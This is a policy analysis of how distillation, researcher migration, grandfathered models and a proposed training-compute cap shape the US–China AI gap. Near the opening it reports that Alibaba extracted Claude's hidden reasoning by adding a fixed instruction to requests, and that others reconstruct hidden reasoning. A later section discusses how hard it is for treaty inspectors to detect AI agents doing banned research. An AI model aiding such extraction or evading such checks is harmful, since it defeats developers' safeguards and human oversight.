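A student model learns more from the reasoning another model writes out than from its answer alone. American developers now hide most of that reasoning, but followers have found ways to get it. Infobae reports that Alibaba made Claude reveal its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company described the same result in Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would also fall if distillers got better at hiding. OpenAI has reported a similar drop in its own tests, where, according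 to ChinaTalk, the success rate of people asked to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt that this will last, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around it. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

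Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills from copying better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is one number, nearly everything worth copying is in the working, which the leader can hide. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code, the edits and the commands it ran. A follower can test that code, keep what works and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories have copied most in coding and come closest to the frontier there.

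Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result of its measures to block access. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too hard to beat and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that even partial protection helps a leader, because followers that can copy only older models will lag further behind.

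### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one combined scale, so it can show how long after an American model a Chinese model first reached the same score. According to Epoch AI, the best model since 2023 has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months.

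These figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure in advance. The two are equal if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did. A follower that is six months behind but moves at half the leader's speed needs a year to reach today's frontier.

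Under a cap, the backward-looking gap could be badly misleading. If the leader and the follower both stopped improving today, the difference between their models would stay the same, but the backward-looking gap would grow by a month every month.

Release dates also distort the figures. Epoch AI dates a model from its public release, but ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead. Progress also comes in jumps, so a ranking taken on the day of a release overstates the position of whoever has just released a model. According to the Associated Press, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

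The gap may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026. It adds that the lag could now grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models' reasoning. Most of the strong open models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are largely the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though a recent change in the index's methods had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

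### How much of the gap copying has closed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much copying helps followers, according to ChinaTalk. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months without copying. Using evidence such as the R1 experiments, it estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

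The leader's advantage in effective compute converts to months roughly as in the waiting-time formula for chips, with that advantage as the gap and the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier as g. For a 16-fold advantage to equal 13 months, effective compute must grow about 13-fold a year, close to the elevenfold growth that Fogelson and colleagues use. Halving the lag corresponds to taking the square root of the advantage, so if distillation halves the lag, it must cut the advantage from 16-fold to fourfold. This is why 80,000 Hours can describe the same estimate as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

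The fourfold estimate is also consistent with Epoch AI's "several-fold", but IFP and Epoch AI both rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement provides less support than it seems to. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15 per cent and that of all other countries besides the United States at 10 per cent. That leaves the United States with about 75 per cent, or five times China's share. With the same growth rate, the formula converts a fivefold advantage into a lead of seven and a half months, which is roughly the lag that Epoch AI observes, so distillation would have contributed almost nothing. The ratio between leading laboratories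 is probably the better guide, because national totals include many chips that never train a frontier model.

After correcting for release dates, ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories about nine months behind. If that is right, only four of IFP's 13 months are left for distillation, cheap data, theft and everything else combined. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that all this copying is worth more than 6.5 months. Both estimates can be right only if the American compute advantage is worth more than IFP calculates. Anthropic goes further, arguing that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

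In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. On present evidence, it could contribute anything from very little to more than half a year of progress. Several months seems most likely, given how much effort Chinese companies have put into getting the data.

### What a cap would change

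What a cap would do to copying is a matter of inference, drawn from years in which compute was growing fast.

A cap would remove the part of the gap that copying has failed to close. Followers fall short today mainly because a student model trained with a tenth of the compute cannot match all of its teacher's abilities. If both were trained at the cap, the student would no longer have to be smaller, and followers could copy many of the methods and much of the data that still set the leaders apart. A leader would expose each discovery to copying once it sold a model that used it.

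Copying would also take less time under a cap. Epoch AI assumes that a follower needs about three months to train a new model after learning of an improvement, but with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, 5,200 H100s would finish a training run in nine days.

On the other hand, progress would be slower, so the same efficiency advantage would equal a longer lead. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a fourfold advantage equals a lead of 6.5 months. If training compute stood still and algorithms improved threefold a year, it would equal 15 months. Followers might therefore trail by more months even if their models were closer to the leaders' in capability.

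The limit on post-training in MIRI's agreement could also restrict copying. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's output takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which the agreement would permit with the inspectors' approval. Training the same model on Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, would take more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the limit. A follower would have to select the best of the data or include it in a new model's main training run. Leaders would face the same limit on their own reinforcement learning, so their new models would contain less that took a lot of compute to discover but takes little to copy. This would not apply to their grandfathered models, which a later section covers.

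Followers would probably also have fewer new models to copy. A leader that could no longer win customers with a much larger model might release fewer models, or keep its best ones for its own staff and a few trusted clients. Followers would then have time to finish copying everything already on sale, and they might appear to have caught up while the leader's unreleased models continued to improve.

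If the leader stood still, a follower could catch up by copying but could not get ahead that way. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he did so because he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap with Claude but will hardly ever let a company surpass it. Once a follower had learned all it could from the leader's models, any further progress would have to come from its own researchers.

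## Where the top researchers are and whether they move

Those researchers would matter more under a cap, because a laboratory training at the ceiling can't use extra compute to make up for a poorly designed run. Published papers cover part of how to design a good run. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. Someone who has worked on several large runs may recognise early signs that one is going wrong, or know which kinds of small-test results tend to disappear at full size. Papers are little help with this because they describe the method that worked and leave out most of the failed attempts.

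Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when people talk to each other or change jobs. Epoch AI's list of ways followers learn from leaders includes gossip between researchers and moves from laboratories with plenty of compute to those with little. According to CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, people who moved between the US and China took research practices, networks and experience with them as well as technical skills.

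A departing researcher's knowledge also goes out of date as the leader's methods improve. Good judgement about which experiments to run probably stays useful longer than knowledge of any particular method, but a follower would still need to recruit from the leaders every year or so to keep its lag short.

Nobody has measured how much of a leader's advantage comes from tacit knowledge. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute and data partly because it had too few leading researchers. The same shortage could explain why the early Grok models were inefficient. But bad management or poor data choices could have caused either problem, so these cases are only suggestive.

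### Counting top researchers

The longest-running counts of top AI researchers cover people who publish at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the American think tank MacroPolo, treats these people as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for their country of origin.

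MacroPolo closed in 2025, but two groups repeated its count for that year's conference. The Economist sampled 600 papers at random. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers about 40 per cent of all authors.

| Conference year and source | Authors counted | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
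| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 46–47% | 27–28% | 42–46% |
| 2025, The Economist | almost 4,000 | about 50% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The 2022 row has ranges because later publications report that year's results slightly differently. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts the margin of error at 7 per cent, so these differences mean little. The two counts for 2025 also disagree, perhaps because they selected authors differently. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Carnegie researchers used full career histories that authors had entered on the conference's submission platform. If Chinese authors were more likely to fill in the whole form, the count would overstate China's share. Both counts still put China ahead, whereas in 2019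 it was far behind.

The American share of top researchers fell, but their number in the United States probably rose. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022, so "top" now covers a much larger group. The United States still gains the most from migration. In the Carnegie sample, 2,145 more researchers had moved there than had left, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every American-educated researcher in China, there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, down from 46 three years earlier.

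All these counts depend on publication, which is their main weakness for our purposes. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, whereas many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Google topped the 2022 ranking and Peking University topped the 2025 one, which could mean that Peking University has overtaken Google or that Google's staff now publish less. The counts are therefore a better guide to the supply of able researchers than to who knows how to train a frontier model.

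Information from inside the laboratories is scarce. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model, including designers and marketing staff, and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent took their first degree in China, about the same share as in the United States. America's lead in skilled people therefore depends heavily on people educated in China, the country most likely to catch up with it.

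### Who stays and who goes home

Most top Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The rate was similar in older data from Georgetown University's CSET, in which nine out of ten Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

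The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. This is not directly comparable with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because they followed people who were already in America in 2019, while The Economist took a new group of authors each time and included those who had studied in other countries. The two results are compatible if established researchers stay put while newer graduates go home more often. A University of Texas doctoral student quoted by KrASIA guessed that 30 per cent of the AI researchers around him return to China, which is close to The Economist's figure but is only one person's impression.

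A larger change is that fewer people leave China. The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 57 per cent in 2022 and 69 per cent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment says this is probably because China's AI industry offers more jobs and American visas are harder to get. The US government has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students for years, and the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

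The few who do go back can have a large effect. Of the ten returnees that Sheehan and Zhuang found, two had founded companies, two had senior roles at large technology firms and five were professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher, has since moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Unlike new graduates, researchers who come directly from a leading laboratory can bring recent knowledge of its methods.

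China also tries to stop knowledge from leaving. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), new rules let Beijing bar citizens who break export controls from going abroad for months or years if their actions threaten national industrial or technological security. The rules could help Chinese companies keep their staff. They might also discourage some Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since leaving again could be harder, but there is no evidence of that yet.

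### DeepSeek's home-trained team

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a team that got close to the frontier without hiring most of its staff from the leaders. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked up the careers of everyone who wrote the company's main papers, first in 2025 and again for a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution. The update covers 356 authors across seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

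Foreign experience was more common at the centre of the team. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had never had an affiliation outside China. The Economist, however, reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both can be true, because a year as a visiting researcher counts as an affiliation but doesn't lead to a degree, and the two "core" groups are different. The earlier study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 per cent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the country.

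The 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited group in the update, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, and that China also produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Citations are an imperfect measure of skill, partly because DeepSeek's success raised them. The whole team's median rose from 249 to 681 in a year as other researchers took up its 2025 work.

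DeepSeek shows that a follower can build a strong team mostly from its own universities. But DeepSeek could read American papers and has also copied from American models, so its success doesn't show that the team worked everything out alone. Few other followers could repeat its approach, because DeepSeek recruits in a country that educates about half of all NeurIPS authors, and most states have a tiny fraction of that supply.

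### Mistral and the middle powers

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, after one had worked at Google DeepMind and the other two at Meta. Epoch AI mentions that researchers have also moved there from OpenAI. Abecassis and colleagues count Mistral and DeepSeek among the companies whose models came close to the frontier for less money. A firm like Mistral starts with knowledge its founders gained while working at leading companies, so it needs fewer home-trained specialists than DeepSeek did. But it depends on people choosing to leave well-paid jobs.

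Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or now working in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that a group of middle powers could "call home" a large proportion of them. The 87 are an upper limit on how many of these researchers the middle powers could recruit, because they include people who left decades ago and have families, companies or professorships in America. Citations also build up over a career, so the list probably favours senior academics over the younger engineers who run large training jobs.

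The middle powers have had mixed success at keeping their own graduates. In the Carnegie data, South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its top researchers, more than China does, and KAIST, a South Korean university, ranks third in the world. Two Singaporean universities have entered the top 20. Europe keeps only 60 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the United States, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the ranking. A European state that wanted to train models at the compute ceiling would have to persuade more of its graduates to stay and bring back others who had left.

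### Pay and neighbours

Pay is one reason researchers leave. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays junior researchers 14 monthly salaries a year of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 in total. Even after adjusting for China's lower prices, the American labs pay about twice as much. They also pay far more for the few researchers they want most, and often hire them from rivals.

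Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie count, believes Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom. He may mean the top of the market. In Ginger River Review's *What China’s AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, the recruiter Max Xiao confirms that some new PhDs in China get packages worth 3 million yuan (about $445,000), but such offers are rare and much of their value is usually in bonuses, shares or options. He puts most people's yearly cash pay at $45,000 to $74,000. None of these figures comes from a systematic survey. They suggest a large gap in typical pay between China and Silicon Valley, but don't show how far the best Chinese offers fall short.

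Researchers also like to work near other researchers. AI World finds that the work presented at NeurIPS in 2025 came increasingly from three hubs: Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. Researchers in these cities can change employers without moving, and they hear sooner what is working elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks this exchange between neighbouring firms probably favours the leading laboratories around San Francisco. A state can raise salaries in a single budget, but building up a group of good employers in one city would take much longer.

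### Hiring under a cap

Nobody has seen researchers respond to a cap, so how one would affect these choices is conjecture. The best evidence that equal compute would help followers comes from China. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, people who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but by 2025 China offered many opportunities to work at the forefront. As those opportunities grew, more Chinese researchers stayed. With a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory in Seoul or Paris could likewise let its staff train a model as large as any new one in the world.

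But better jobs at home were only one of several changes in those years, and China's laboratories attracted people despite having far less compute than their American rivals. Compute may therefore matter less to researchers than interesting work, good colleagues or family. A cap on individual training runs would also leave laboratories with unequal compute for experiments, so an ambitious researcher could still test many more ideas at OpenAI than at a smaller laboratory.

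A low compute cap would also make salaries a larger share of the cost of competing. A team of fifty junior researchers at American pay costs $17.5 million a year, about five times the price of a training run at 10^24 FLOP. At DeepSeek's pay, the same team costs $5 million to $10 million. A follower that could easily afford the computation might struggle to pay the researchers. At 10^26 FLOP, where a run costs a hundred times as much, salaries would hardly matter.

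Leaders could afford to outbid almost anyone. Hiring those fifty people would cost OpenAI 0.35 per cent of what it spent on research compute in 2024. Paying $10 million a year to each of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers would cost $310 million, or about 6 per cent of the same budget. If larger training runs were illegal, a leader would have more reason to spend money on hiring, and each hire would weaken a rival as well as strengthen the leader's own team.

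Higher pay doesn't always persuade researchers to move, though. The group of 31 was as large in 2026 as a year earlier, which suggests that DeepSeek's core staff mostly stayed despite the pay gap. However, a paper's author list can include people who have already left. Visa rules would keep out some who wanted to move, and Beijing's exit rules might stop others. A cap could also reduce what leaders can offer. Xiao points out that many AI companies make no money and are valuable because people believe in the industry's future. If a cap weakened that belief, researchers' shares and options would be worth less at both leading and following firms.

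A low cap would probably make it easier for experienced staff to leave and start their own firms, since they would no longer need billions of dollars to train a model as large as any other new one. Many of these firms would probably open close to the laboratories their founders had left, because founders who already live near San Francisco have colleagues, investors and families nearby. Of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States, three had founded companies, all in that country. This movement of staff would help new companies catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would do much less for a state trying to catch up with the United States.

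## Models, data and chips that leaders keep from before the cap

A leading laboratory keeps its models and chips even when its researchers leave. If a cap allows continued use of models trained before it took effect, the leader can use a model that no newcomer may lawfully build. In the worked example with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the leader's old model was trained with 500 times as much compute as any new model could use.

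Miotti's draft would ban models that leaders keep from before the cap, while MIRI's would let people continue using them. Under MIRI's draft, the size of the leaders' advantage would depend on what else owners may do with these models.

### What MIRI's draft allows

Scher and colleagues would let data centres keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, while inspectors check that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Selling access to an old model would therefore stay legal, and it could become more profitable because no rival could train a larger one. The owner might earn money from the same model for years, whereas today a larger or better one replaces a leading model within months. Developers would have good reason to finish their largest runs just before the cap starts.

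Improving an old model would be much harder. The draft counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP per run. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 0.02 per cent of the original computation. The article on training does not make clear whether successive runs on the same model count together towards the limit. If they don't, an owner could keep improving a model in small steps, but would need the inspectors' approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP.

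The limit is tightest for the largest models, because training them on each token takes more compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla work suggests about twenty training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP produces a model with about 2 trillion parameters, and 10^23 FLOP would train it on only about 8 billion new tokens. The same 10^23 FLOP could train a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, on 450 billion.

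The draft's articles on training and research contain no rule specifically on distillation. A student model would count as a new model, so its developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP. But runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft counts data generation as a method of creating frontier models, so the officials who keep the list could decide whether to allow training on an old model's output.

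### Teaching new models with an old one

If allowed, a leader could pass some of an old model's ability to new models under the cap. Followers can try this too, but only from the text they get as paying customers. The leader can also see the reasoning that is hidden from customers and the probability the model assigns to every possible next token.

The owner would also benefit from how the draft counts computation. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Writing text does not adjust them, so the computation an old model uses to write lessons would apparently not count towards the student's limit. A leader could have the old model attempt each problem many times, keep the best answers and train the student on those alone, and only the last step would count as training.

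The uncounted computation could be very large. By the Chinchilla rule, the old model in the example has about 22 times as many parameters as a new model at the ceiling. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. The old model would therefore use about seven and a half times as much computation to generate each token as the new model would use to train on it. If the leader kept only one answer in ten, the ratio would rise to 75. At that rate, generating enough data for a whole training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP of inference.

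Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 10 per cent of their rated speed, could do that in about ten days. A follower with 520 H100s, enough to finish a training run at the ceiling in 90 days, would need more than 40 years for the same task. These figures are illustrative, since real models depart from the Chinchilla rule and no sensible developer would train a model only on another model's answers.

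An old model can also write practice problems for a new model, grade its attempts and pick useful documents out of a large collection of web pages. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025. A leader whose old model is unusually good at judging data could keep making such gains after followers had used up the public datasets. But followers could copy from the resulting models once the leader sold them.

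### How much research AI already does

AI systems could help a leader most by finding better algorithms, because every new model trained at the cap would benefit. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 for no AI involvement to AL5 for work with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

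In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by extracting about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so Anthropic relied on its own product for the assessment. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data,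 which might allow an independent check.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no staff time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it only helps with, or smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments still wait for chips. Anthropic says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

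Earlier that month, OpenAI similarly announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached what it calls an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

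Suppose AI assistance doubled the pace of a leader's research while a follower had no such help. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise grow threefold a year, the leader's would grow ninefold, and its lead in efficiency over the follower would triple every year. The grandfathered model would have a shorter useful life, however, because the leader's new models would match it after 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

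MIRI's agreement would ban much of this research, including the part that AI agents do. Enforcing the ban could be difficult because most of the proposed checks, which include interviews, records of who works where, and rewards for whistleblowers, suit human researchers. Auditors inside companies might notice prohibited work by AI agents, but Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to show that an existing model is not doing dangerous research than to show that nobody is training a new one. They considered the problem manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the field much on their own. A year later, that judgement looks less safe if Anthropic's figures are roughly right. If governments take longer to agree a cap, the models that leaders keep will be able to do more research.

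### Running more copies for longer

Chips that the cap bars from training larger models can still run existing ones, in more copies or for longer on each problem. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents could run 174 times as many copies of a given model as a follower's 10,000.

How far this makes up for less training depends on whether someone can check the answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a test reliably recognises a correct solution, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

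1 − (1 − p)^k

A new model at the ceiling would cost about a twenty-second as much to run as the old model in the example, so its owner could make 22 attempts at a problem for the cost of one attempt by the old model. Together, those attempts would have a 68 per cent chance of solving the problem if each had a 5 per cent chance, but only a 2 per cent chance if each had a 0.1 per cent chance. Extra attempts won't help if the model lacks a fact it needs.

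Checking can help even more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. If a test catches every mistake and the model gets one more try at each failed step, its accuracy per step rises to 99.99 per cent, and it has an even chance of finishing about 6,900 steps. In practice, a model that gets a step wrong is likely to get it wrong again for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller.

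Software and mathematical proofs are fairly easy to check in this way, but business plans and legal advice are not. Even on some science and mathematics tests, Ho attributes a roughly tenfold gain to reasoning before answering, far less than the 500-fold difference between the old model and the ceiling. Adding chips also can't speed up one line of reasoning indefinitely, because a model has to write each token before the next.

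A follower with a good new model could offset the leader's advantage from a grandfathered model in some fields by spending more on inference. But the leader can also spend more on inference, with either its grandfathered model or a new one, and it has far more chips. Once everyone trains at the ceiling, inference is one of the main things a richer developer can still buy more of.

MIRI's agreement could make these differences in chips last longer. The United States and China could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth, and the agreement would ban work on more efficient designs. Followers that joined could buy chips from other members, but they might struggle to buy enough to match fleets built before the cap. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, or switch off hardware they could not verify. If those restrictions applied equally,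 OpenAI would still have 174 times the follower's capacity.

### User data and training environments

A popular service also produces data. When people correct an answer, reject a piece of code or give up on a task, the developer learns where its model fails. If a model from before the cap remained the best on the market, it would keep attracting users, and its owner could keep collecting this data to train new models.

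A low cap limits how much data a leader could use in a training run. By the Chinchilla rule, a run at 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 trillion tokens if each averaged 10,000, so a service with a few hundred million long conversations could supply enough data for a whole run. Beyond that, more data would help mainly by letting the developer select better examples, especially of rare and difficult tasks.

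Reinforcement learning environments don't count as compute either. A leader that bought thousands of them before the cap could reuse them on every new model. Followers could buy many of the same environments later at lower prices, but not the ones a leader built from its own staff's work or its customers' problems.

The treaty could itself expose some of this material. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would have supervised access to the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, with rules against copying it. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information.

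### RAND's model of lasting advantage

A leader could use these assets to extend its lead. A better model attracts more users, their data and money improve the next model, and the profits buy more chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when such a cycle closes a gap and when it widens it permanently. Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage.

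The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, after AI has become able to replace human labour completely. It tracks the gap in the quality of their technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income per person (y). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity. Once any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

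change in x = λ_x × x + β × min(z, h)

change in z = ρ × x + λ_z × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μ × y + λ_h × h

The income gap, y, depends on x, z and a further gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The τ term slows the spread of AI when a country lacks the chips to run it. The other parameters have these meanings and ranges:

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
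|---|---|---|
| λ_x | Whether a technology gap shrinks by itself (negative) or feeds its own growth (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast a gap in use shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |

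When both sides have enough hardware and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps close if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

The first condition means that, on balance, the gaps shrink by themselves. The second means that they shrink faster than use and technology reinforce each other. If λ_x is positive, the second condition fails, because λ_z is always negative. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion, because better AI then helps its owner build even better AI.

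If hardware is scarce, a leader can reinvest its higher income in chips, use AI more widely and learn from that use. With fast-adjusting capital, the gap then grows when

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

Slow-adjusting capital delays a widening gap but does not prevent one.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random parameters. In about a fifth, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those cases, 96 per cent involved a positive λ_x, and most of the remaining 4 per cent came from reinvestment in hardware. In the runs that diverged by less than 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

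These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The range for λ_x makes it positive in five-eighths of draws, and every such run diverges. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, more than half converged and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma derived the top of the range from estimates of how much automated research might speed up software, then assumed that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader. He also acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. If followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap in the model would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

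### What the model implies for a capped world

Sytsma does not model a compute cap, so applying his equations to one is inference. They suggest that keeping a model from before the cap would not by itself make a leader's advantage permanent. The old model would give the leader a larger advantage at the start, but the size of that advantage does not affect whether the conditions for convergence hold. Those conditions depend on whether the old model makes later advances easier for its owner than for others.

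A cap would probably lower β, because it would limit the computation developers could use to turn experience into better models. It might also make λ_x more negative, since followers could copy new models faster when nobody could train larger ones. A cap on training alone would have little effect on μ, because leaders could still spend their income on chips, but a limit on chip production would reduce μ.

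Suppose λ_x and λ_h are both −0.2, μ is 0.05 and hardware is scarce. The gap then widens only if β is above 0.6, so a cap that cut β from 0.8 to 0.4 would make a widening gap start to close. But if the leader's old models did enough research to make λ_x positive, the gap would widen at any value of β.

Another of Sytsma's simulations suggests that a cap would help followers more if it came before AI could carry out most research by itself. In it, a follower starts restricting the leader's technology and hardware once the leader is five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6.2 per cent of those with one. The comparison with a cap is loose, because a cap would bind both sides.

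The model describes whole economies, but a firm can gain or lose a lead much faster than a country can. It also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under human control, which the people drafting these treaties doubt.

### What wears the advantage down

A grandfathered model becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date. Its owner can give it access to recent documents, but can teach it only a little through further training. Meanwhile, if efficiency improved sixfold each year, new models trained at the ceiling would match the old model in the example after three and a half years. But if MIRI's research ban worked well, progress could nearly stop, and the old model might keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted.

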